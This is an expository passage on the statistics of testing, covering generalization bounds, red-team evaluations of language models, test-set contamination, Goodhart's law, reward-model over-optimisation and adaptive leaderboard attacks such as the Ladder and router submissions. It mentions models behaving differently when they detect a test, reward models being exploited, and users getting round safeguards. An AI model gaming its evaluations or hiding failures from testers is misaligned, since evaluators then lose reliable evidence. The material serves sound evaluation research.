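For the 21-dimensional triage class and 1,000 training records, this margin is 98 points, so the bound is nearly uninformative. Reducing the margin to 4.6 points takes about a million training records, whereas 1,000 fresh test patients would give 3.9. The paper describes the formula as intentionally conservative in small samples, and tighter versions exist, but all bounds of this type need a wider margin because they must hold for every rule in the class. Learning theorists call the underlying property uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, the training error is close to the true error for all the rules in the class at once.

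For large neural networks, the margin becomes too wide to be useful. In a typical bound it grows like √(p/m), where p is the number of parameters and m is the number of training examples. The networks discussed in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* typically have millions more parameters than examples, so the margin is over 100 percentage points. In 2017, Zhang and others trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. It made no training errors and did well on new photographs. When they gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network again, it still made no training errors, but it did no better than guessing on the test. A bound that depends only on the class of rules and the number of examples must be loose enough to allow for the result with random labels, so it cannot explain why the network did well when trained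 on the real ones.

Theorists have tried to tighten these bounds by measuring features of the trained network, such as how far training moved its parameters from their starting values. According to the thesis, many of the resulting bounds grow as the training set gets larger, even though the network's performance improves. The thesis also includes examples in which every bound based on uniform convergence provably fails, although the network does well on new data. These results show that the explanation of why large networks work is incomplete, but they don't affect a test on fresh examples, because the test doesn't depend on that explanation.

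### When the test finds no mistakes

Suppose that the triage rule gets all 1,000 test patients right. Hoeffding's inequality still allows a true error of 3.9%, since its margin is the same for every score, but a direct calculation does much better. A rule with true error p gets n independent patients right with probability (1 − p)^n. The hospital can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

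p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it for doctors in a 1983 article called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" The upper bound is 0.3% for 1,000 clean trials and 0.03% for 10,000. It shrinks in inverse proportion to n, so it never reaches zero.

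At a hospital with 60,000 arrivals a year, an error rate of 0.3% means 180 misjudged patients a year. If all 1,048,576 combinations of symptoms were equally likely, a rule with that error rate would get about 3,100 of them wrong. But a few common combinations account for most real arrivals, so the rule could be wrong about nearly all the combinations, provided that those it gets wrong together make up less than 0.3% of arrivals.

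A team can test the rule directly on a particular group of patients, but only if someone has thought of that group. If the hospital tests the rule on 300 patients who are confused but have no fever, and the rule gets all of them right, the bound on its error rate for that group is 1%, however rare such patients are among ordinary arrivals.

### Failures too rare to test for

An error rate of 0.3% would be unacceptable in many machines. An airliner's flight-control computers are commonly required to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand running side by side.

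Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA developed this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and they looked for ways round it. They showed that extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults still requires an excessive amount of testing. Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a vote among their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that this gain depends entirely on assuming independence. Separate teams may go wrong on the same difficult cases, and confirming that they don't, at such low failure rates, would take an impractical amount of testing.

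The same calculation appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which suggests combining components such as a car's camera, radar and laser sensors, or several models that each screen for malicious inputs. The paper states explicitly that the components must fail independently. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because models trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs.

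Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. If an observer starts by giving equal weight to every possible failure rate and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, they should put the probability that it will survive another s hours at t/(t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, they should expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, they need 99,000 clean hours. An observer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident, but much of that confidence comes from those reasons and not from the run.

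*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Since even an excellent fleet would probably have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Cars that already carry passengers cover distance much faster, but testing them this way involves the public in the test.

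Shorter tests can still support weaker claims. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. "Probably" is about right, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of such a run. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is three per million miles.

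### Red-team tests of language models

A red team is a group that tries to make a system misbehave before its users or enemies do. For language models, this usually means sending prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and developers often report that few or none of the prompts succeeded. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a report should change anyone's mind. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a company that secures software interfaces (APIs). Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check it.

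Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one the model has an elevated rate of harmful answers, p_u, and under the other it has an acceptable rate, p_s. If all n prompts produce harmless answers, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 gives a Λ of 0.073, so someone who began with even odds should end up about 7% sure that the model has the higher rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the same person should still be about 44% sure.

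A simpler standard is that a bad model should have less than a 5% chance of passing. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If it gives them to 0.1%, the test needs 2,995 prompts, and the model would pass AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time. Kaur's figures for several standards are below. In each, the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

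| What a clean result has to achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a bad model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

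The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is safe, the bottom row applies.

For any fixed budget there is a harm rate below which no clean result meets the chosen standard. If testers can run at most N independent prompts, if the acceptable rate is r times the elevated one, and if the odds have to fall to a fraction τ of their earlier value, the boundary is approximately:

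p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N · (1 − r))

With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, even a perfect result would not halve the odds, so Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The 100,000 figure is an assumption about how many prompts testers can run. Ten times as many would lower the boundary tenfold, provided the extra prompts were independent. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

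The evidence from a single harmful answer also depends on which rates are being compared. Suppose that one of 520 prompts succeeds. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result favours the lower one, because we would expect about five successes at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, one success favours the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result would be for the lower one. One reproducible success is also nearly decisive evidence that the model can produce a certain harmful answer at all, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

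Kaur then compares eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of catching a model with a 1% harm rate. None has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% rate, and the largest has 2,100. The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

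The audit's calculations use only the number of prompts in each suite, together with harm rates that Kaur assumed. One of the eight suites, XSTest, is represented by 250 harmless prompts that measure whether a model refuses too much, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what suites of these sizes could establish at best, and doesn't assess the quality of their prompts.

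Better prompts can provide more evidence than additional ones. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chances that a whole red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If skilled testers would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth. The same reduction would take thousands of ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the testers would break 90% of both kinds, a failed campaign provides no evidence. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a developer has to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and the result applies to the model under test only if that model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

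### What the bounds assume

All of these calculations, from Hoeffding's inequality to Kaur's table, depend on the same five assumptions:

1. The test cases are independent draws.
2. They come from the distribution that the rule will meet in use.
3. The rule was fixed before the test and hasn't changed since.
4. The scoring is correct.
5. The test set is fresh, that is, free of contamination.

Prompts in a safety benchmark are rarely independent, because their writers often produce many variations on one template. A model that refuses the first variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much evidence as 274 independent ones, which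 is fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence. The correction is approximate, but a clean result is weaker evidence when results within a template are positively correlated.

The result also depends on what the testers count. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and that one of the four prompts produced a worse response in only about half of its samples. The figures support an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. They don't measure the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

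The assumption about the distribution fails more often than the others, and the bounds do not show when it has failed. A language model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* may do badly on tweets, although both are in English. In principle, a shift in the mix of inputs, like the one at the second hospital, can make a rule with a clean test wrong nearly every time. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and malicious users might write prompts much more like the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

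People also react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety record collected before that change. Attackers deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

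The bounds apply only to the exact rule that the hospital tested. If its engineers retrain the rule, they need a new test. If they choose the best of several rules by test score, the bound for a single rule no longer holds. Scoring errors also affect the bound. If an automated judge misses half of all harmful answers, the bound from 1,000 apparently clean trials rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

### Testing on examples the model may have seen

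Developers train large language models on much of the public internet, and tests end up there too, so it is hard to guarantee that a test set is fresh. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what an evaluator can still find out if the developer may have trained on the test set. In the basic version, the developer and the evaluator have the same n examples with correct answers. The developer may use them in any way, including to deceive the evaluator. The evaluator sees only the model's answers on those examples and has to estimate the model's true error.

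Talwar shows that this is usually impossible, with an argument that needs only two models.

1. The first model gives the right answer on every test example and on every other input.
2. The second gives the right answer on every test example and the wrong answer on every other input.
3. The evaluator sees identical answers from both, and so has to give both the same estimate.
4. Their true errors differ by the probability that the next input is not among the test examples, so for at least one of the models the estimate is wrong by half of that probability or more.

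If all 1,048,576 combinations of symptoms were equally likely, 1,000 records would leave that probability at 99.9%, and the evaluator could do no better than answer "50%" every time. An accurate estimate is possible only if a limited number of inputs account for nearly the whole distribution. Talwar calls such distributions amenable and proves that the evaluator can succeed on them. The evaluator notes which inputs appear in one part of the sample, then scores the model on the other part, counting any input that didn't appear in the first part as a mistake.

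Memorisation does no harm in this case, because the model has memorised the inputs that people will send. Talwar's example is a chatbot for a public transport agency. Many passengers will ask how much a monthly pass costs, so the evaluator should include that question even if it appears many times in the training data. Removing it to avoid contamination would make the test less representative.

The method needs far more data than a fresh test. If k inputs cover most of the distribution, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to k. A devious developer can place the model's mistakes on inputs that happen to be rarer in the sample than in real use, and only a large sample limits how much error this can hide.

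Some real distributions are concentrated enough. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 different words made up nearly 93% of the total, so an evaluator could use a manageable vocabulary to test a program that reads English aloud. Chatbot conversations are less promising. Talwar cites a finding that 66 kinds of task cover more than 30% of the prompts sent to ChatGPT, but two requests for the same kind of task can differ in almost every word. Treating them as one input assumes that a model that handles one will handle the other, which may not be true if the model has memorised the first.

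An evaluator who can query the model further can solve the problem completely with new examples whose right answers are known, and 1,000 of them restore the margin of 4.3 points. If right answers are hard to get, new inputs without answers can help, provided the evaluator knows enough about the form of the correct rule. Suppose it is a parity rule, meaning that the right answer depends on whether the patient has an odd number of symptoms from some unknown list. For any patient x and a random pattern of symptoms r, let x⊕r be x with each symptom in r switched from present to absent or from absent to present. Under every parity rule, the answers for r and x⊕r together determine the answer for x.

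The evaluator can therefore check the model's answer for any patient by asking about two random-looking ones, repeating this with other patterns, and taking the majority vote as the corrected answer. If the model is close to some parity rule, the corrected answers follow that rule exactly. There are only 2^20 parity rules on 20 symptoms, so if inputs are uniformly random, a union bound puts the chance that any wrong rule fits 25 labelled records at about 3%. The bound is useful here because the class of rules is small, unlike the class of functions a large network can represent. So if the corrected answers match the labelled records, they are very probably right everywhere, even if the developer trained on those records. Finally, the evaluator counts how often the model's own answers differ from the corrected ones on new patients to get the model's error rate.

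Computer scientists have such self-correctors for parities and a few other mathematical families, but nobody knows whether correct triage, let alone correct conversation, belongs to any of them. Talwar also proves that if the labelled examples leave more than one candidate for the correct rule, no number of additional unlabelled questions can reduce the evaluator's error to zero. The model may have learned a wrong candidate that fits every label, and its answers would then look as consistent as if it had learned the right one.

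The impossibility proof assumes a developer who builds a model to mislead, which is a much worse case than a web crawler picking up some test questions by accident. Talwar leaves open whether any reasonable restrictions on developers could be verified by an evaluator and make evaluation possible again. Researchers have to measure separately how much leaked questions raise the scores of real models.

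## Theory: what happens when rules are selected by their test score

The 4.3-point margin for a test on 1,000 patients applies only to a single rule chosen in advance, but developers usually score many rules and keep the one that scores highest. That rule's score is too high on average, because a rule can come first partly by luck.

### The best of 10,000 coin-tossing rules

Suppose a team enters 10,000 triage rules, and in each rule a coin toss decides every patient's result, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. On 1,000 test patients, a rule gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √1000/2, or 15.8. The highest of 10,000 independent results is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the average, so the best rule gets about 561 patients right and scores 56%.

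A single coin-tossing rule has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of scoring about 56% or better, so that score would be strong evidence of skill for a rule fixed in advance. Among 10,000 such rules, it is about as likely as not that at least one will score that high. The union bound corrects for this if the team counts every rule it tried. For 10,000 rules the margin is 7.8 points, so a best score of 56% is no evidence that the winner beats a coin. On 1,000 new patients, the winner's expected score is 50%.

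Trying more rules raises the best score slowly. With a million coin-tossing rules, it would be about 57.7%.

### Over-fitting and the four variants of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats over-fitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. The goal is accuracy on the whole distribution, and the measure is accuracy on a finite sample. Early in training both improve, because most changes that help on the sample also help elsewhere. Once the learner has fit the patterns that the sample shares with the distribution, further gains come from fitting chance features of the sample. Accuracy on the sample then keeps rising while accuracy on the distribution levels off or falls. With large neural networks, accuracy on the distribution sometimes falls and then recovers as training continues, a pattern called double descent that classical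 learning theory did not predict.

A common remedy is early stopping, in which developers watch the score on a separate set of validation examples and stop training when it gets worse. But because they choose the stopping point by the validation score, that score tends to be somewhat optimistic too.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest of their four mechanisms regressional, and they write it as:

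M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

M is the measure, G is the goal, and the last term is random noise with average μ and variance σ². A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lot of favourable noise. Suppose that 10,000 serious triage rules have true accuracies spread in a bell curve around 90%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that luck on the 1,000 test patients adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If the noise is independent across rules, the top scorer will get about 95.3%, and its true accuracy will be about 92.8%. Its score is 2.5 points too high, but the selected rule is still 2.8 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any inexact measure has this effect.

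In the extremal variant, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. In the causal variant, the people who use a measure intervene and change what it depends on. Someone who uses records of wind speed to site windmills may build so many that the windmills slow the wind. In the adversarial variant, other people with their own aims exploit the measure. The usual example is a possibly legendary reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

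Scoring the winner on a fresh sample from the same distribution reveals only some of these failures. The gap between a score and what people want has two parts:

score − what people want = (score − true accuracy) + (true accuracy − what people want)

A fresh sample replaces the luck in the first bracket and leaves the second bracket unchanged.

| Variant | How it could arise in triage | What a fresh sample from the same distribution reveals |
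|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The team keeps the rule that was luckiest on the test patients | The luck, because the score falls back towards true accuracy |
| Extremal | Agreeing with the senior doctor usually means better care, but the very best scorers also copy her mistakes | Nothing, because the new records contain the same kinds of mistakes |
| Causal | The hospital raises its scores by leaving difficult patients out of the records | Nothing, if the new records leave them out too |
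| Adversarial | A vendor trains its rule on leaked test records, or patients learn which symptoms get them seen sooner | The effect of the leak, but not the change in patients' behaviour |

### When more selection does harm

In the coin-tossing example, selection neither helped nor did harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out when it does harm, using the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the gap between them. They assume at first that the gap is independent of the goal, and calculate whether M and G are still correlated among the candidates with the highest M. Under a weak Goodhart's law the correlation falls to zero, so further selection is useless, while under a strong one it becomes negative and further selection does harm. The outcome depends largely on the tail of the gap's distribution, which describes how quickly large gaps become rare.

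Suppose that the candidates' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. First, let the gap follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. To pass a threshold of 2, a candidate of quality 0 needs a gap of at least 2, and a candidate of quality 1 needs a gap of at least 1. The second candidate is therefore e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to pass. This ratio is the same at every threshold above 1, and so is the average quality of the candidates who pass, which is about 0.90.

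Now let the gap follow a power law, with the chance of exceeding x falling in proportion to x^−2.5. At a threshold of 2, a perfect candidate is 5.7 times as likely to pass as a worthless one. At a threshold of 10 it is only 1.3 times as likely, because a gap above 10 is almost as common as a gap above 9. The stricter threshold selects worse candidates on average. As the threshold rises further, the average quality of the candidates that pass falls back towards 0.5, the average before selection.

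If both the goal and the gap follow bell curves, the correlation shrinks extremely slowly as selection gets stricter, and the goal keeps improving. If both follow power laws, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the top candidates when the goal has the heavier tail, and a harmful one when the gap does.

A related theorem covers goals with no upper limit. If the gap's tail is heavier than exponential, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, then the average goal among selected candidates approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. This result is called "catastrophic Goodhart", although selecting is no worse on average than not selecting as long as the gap is independent of the goal. A better candidate needs a smaller gap to pass, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

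Chance error in a test score has a very light tail, because Hoeffding's inequality shows that large deviations from true accuracy are extremely rare. Picking the top scorer from a fixed list of rules is therefore one of the milder cases of selecting on an imperfect measure. The gap between true accuracy and what people want is more dangerous, since no theorem about sampling limits its tail.

When the gap between measure and goal is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough guide, selecting no smaller a fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But this limit can be much stricter than necessary. In one of their own examples, where both tails follow power laws, the limit is 1 candidate in 256, while the harm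 begins only at about 1 in 4 million.

The results also depend heavily on the errors being independent of quality. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the measure has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Raising the threshold can then make the average quality of those who pass as high as desired. If the error is removed for every candidate whose quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean, the measure becomes more accurate, but excellent candidates no longer benefit from lucky errors. Nearly everyone who passes a high threshold is then an ordinary candidate with a large positive error, and as the threshold rises, the average quality of those who pass levels off at one standard deviation above the mean.

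El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the average value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The gap averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest.

### Proxies that leave something out

Limited resources are one reason a gap might depend on the goal. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a model of this, which Neth restates and criticises in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, and more of each is better. Increasing any feature uses some of a limited supply of resources, and each feature has a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some.

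Every feature that the proxy omits is at its lowest value when the proxy is at its maximum. If one were higher, reducing it would free resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts, which would raise the proxy further.

In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, and the budget limits 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Starting with 3 of each gives a utility of 6, and the best balance within the budget, about 3.32 of each, gives 6.64. But maximising x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, so utility falls to 4.25.

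Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition under which this happens, called compactness. For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. This means nobody can keep trading one feature for another indefinitely without exceeding the resource limit or falling below that level. They proved that, under this condition, maximising a proxy eventually drives true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

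Neth objects that this proviso may not hold. Someone who starts with 2 of each feature has a utility of 4, so ending at 4.25 is an improvement. Losing y does limited damage because y cannot fall below zero. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy can surely do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are today. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, but it makes clear that people would have to show that a particular proxy omits something too important to lose.

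Like the original theorem, Neth's result describes only the end point of optimisation, so moderate use of a proxy may still do good. The model also assumes that every improvement uses up some of the budget, so it excludes changes that improve several things without using any of it, such as fixing a programming error.

### Learned rewards

Developers often cannot write down a formula for the goal, so they train a reward model, a learned rule that predicts how good people would judge an output to be. They then train the system's policy, the learned rule that controls its behaviour, to earn high predicted rewards. In 2024 Lukas Fluri and others proved that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But they also proved that, for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which the resulting policy can be very bad.

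For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is right about every output except one worthless kind, which it gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. If this kind makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test outputs, the average error on the test is 0.0001. But if no other output earns more than 0.9, a policy that maximises the predicted reward will produce only the worthless kind, and its true reward will be 0. Experimenters have measured less extreme over-optimisation in trained reward models.

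A guarantee is possible for policies that stay close to the behaviour on which people checked the reward model. Cassidy Laidlaw and others proved one in 2025, using chi-squared divergence to measure how far the new behaviour is from the old:

χ² = Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / q(x)

Here q(x) is the old probability of output x and p(x) is the new one. Let r be the correlation between predicted and true reward under the old behaviour, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that behaviour. Then:

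true gain ≥ (predicted gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The part of the predicted reward that is unrelated to the true reward has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change in behaviour of size χ² can shift the average of that part by at most √χ² times this standard deviation. If r is 0.9, the predicted gain is 2 and χ² is 5, the true gain is at least 1.1. If χ² is instead 25, the lower bound is negative, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. For the policy that produces only the worthless output, χ² is 9,999.

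Developers more often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) under the new behaviour. It penalises a move to very rare outputs much less than χ² does. Shifting 1% of the probability onto outputs that used to occur once in a trillion gives a KL divergence of only 0.22, but a χ² of 100 million. If the reward model wrongly gives some of those outputs an enormous reward, a KL limit may not stop a policy from using them. Fluri and others showed that such penalties do not remove the problem they had found. A χ² limit is safer but more restrictive, since it rules out behaviour that the old policy almost never produced. It is most useful when the old policy was already competent.

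### Choosing the next rule after seeing the last score

The bounds for 10,000 triage rules assumed that the team had fixed its list before the test. In practice, developers often design later rules based on earlier scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains how this adaptive reuse of the test set breaks the earlier guarantees.

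1. Hoeffding's inequality requires a rule that does not depend on the test examples.
2. The first rule's score depends on those examples.
3. The developer uses that score to design the second rule, so the second rule depends on the examples too, even if the developer has never seen any of them.
4. Counting two rules in the union bound doesn't repair this. The bound would have to cover every second rule that the developer might have designed after a different first score.

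A score on 1,000 patients can take 1,001 values, so 100 scores can form 1,001^100 different sequences, each of which could lead the developer to a different final rule. A union bound over all these possible rules has a margin of 59 points, compared with 6.2 points for 100 rules fixed in advance.

In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a simple attack that shows the danger is real. A slightly stronger version goes as follows.

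1. Submit 400 lists of random answers to 1,000 yes/no examples, and note each list's score.
2. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below 50%.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the 400 lists now give.

A random list's score differs from 50% by about 1.3 points on average, so after the reversals a typical list is right on about 51.3% of the examples. For any one example, about 205 of the 400 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right unless the number of correct votes falls more than half a standard deviation below its average, so it is right about 69% of the time.

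The combined list scores about 69%, while the best of the 400 lists scores only about 55%. The combined list's answers on new examples are still random guesses, so its true accuracy is 50%. If someone had fixed 401 rules in advance, all their scores would probably have been within 6.7 points of their true accuracies. The combined list's score is 19 points too high, although the attacker used the feedback only once.

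In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which brings the score to about 64%. They also showed that the attack still works if the published scores are rounded to steps no larger than 1/√n for n examples, which is 3.2 points here. A developer can do something similar unintentionally by trying many small changes, keeping those that raise the score and combining them.

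### Ways to reuse a test set

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout (a "holdout" is a test set). Developers may use the training data however they like, but can access the test set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

1. The developer asks for the accuracy of a rule.
2. Thresholdout calculates the rule's accuracy on the training set and on the test set. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 1 point, plus some random noise.
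3. If the difference is below the threshold, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, Thresholdout returns the test accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that replacing any one test example barely changes the probability of any answer. Developers therefore cannot learn enough about particular examples to fit a rule to them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of rules that over-fit grows no faster than the square of that size.

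However, the proof's constants are large. For 1,000 questions and a budget of 10, the formula requires about 69 million test examples to keep the answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. Smaller test sets may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Their other method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a rule's accuracy is at least 90%. A series of 100 answers has 2^100 possible sequences, so the union bound gives a margin of 19 points on 1,000 examples. If at most five of the answers can be surprising, only about 79 million sequences are possible and the margin falls to 10 points.

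Blum and Hardt's Ladder relies on the same idea. They noticed that a competition needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far. The Ladder publishes a new score when an entry beats the record by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old record. Entrants rarely set records, so they learn little about the test set.

For a fixed accuracy, the Ladder needs a test set that grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. Testing k rules fixed in advance requires the same growth. Answering k adaptive questions accurately requires a test set that grows in proportion to √k. When k increases from 100 to a million, log k triples, while √k increases by a factor of 100.

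The Ladder has practical weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that an entrant can get round it by opening a new account for each submission, since a new account has no record to beat. It also calculates that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take a million test examples, because the required number grows with the inverse cube of the error, rather than the inverse square as for ordinary estimates. The paper acknowledges that the Ladder may do better than its guarantee, since nobody had found an efficient attack that causes as much error as the guarantee allows.

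The basic majority-vote attack soon stalls against the Ladder because the attacker stops getting new feedback. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a shifted version that works, and reports that random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralises it. That standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points on a million examples, but 9.5 on 1,000, which would make most comparisons between entries meaningless.

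### Leaderboards with many criteria

The Ladder's log k guarantee applies to a single ranking. Language models now compete on many tasks at once, and different users care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, examine a leaderboard with d criteria, on which a user can choose any weighting of the criteria and see the best score so far under that weighting. They prove the following about the size of test set needed to keep all these answers accurate, for any fixed accuracy and confidence:

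- If d is fixed, the required size grows as log k.
- If d is at least C · log k for some constant C, it grows as √k, as if the leaderboard had to answer k arbitrary questions.
- Between these two cases, the cost of adaptivity grows exponentially with d.

Allouah and Duchi's example shows why more criteria make the problem harder. Suppose the first model has error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks. A second model, with 40% on both, takes the lead when the tasks have equal weight, because its average error is 40% rather than 50%. A third model, with 90% and 10%, takes the lead when only the second task counts. All three have led under some weighting, and the leaderboard publishes a new score each time a model takes the lead.

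Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can take the lead in turn, each by a set margin under some weighting of the criteria. Frontier capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. An attacker can then make every submission a new leader, so that each published score reveals more about the hidden test set. The Ladder's protection does not hold against this attack because it depends on new leaders being rare.

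Publishing only the leader's name does not keep the required test set size below the √k level. An attacker can narrow down a model's unknown score by repeatedly submitting it alongside models with known scores and seeing which wins. Restricting how users can weight the criteria helps much more. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the required size reaches the √k level only when the number of criteria is roughly proportional to k. But users who care about a mixture of tasks then can't make the comparison they need.

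The theorem concerns the worst case and does not give a value for C, so it cannot show whether a real leaderboard with five or ten criteria is in danger. Allouah and Duchi tested this by running an attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

1. They used a separate set of calibration examples to choose two strong models that make different mistakes.
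2. They built thousands of random routers. A router sends each prompt to one of the two models, according to a random rule fixed in advance.
3. They submitted the routers to a leaderboard that scored them on one part of the benchmark, the reused examples.
4. They combined the routers that the feedback favoured into a final router, by majority vote on each prompt.
5. They scored the final router on held-out examples from the same benchmark.

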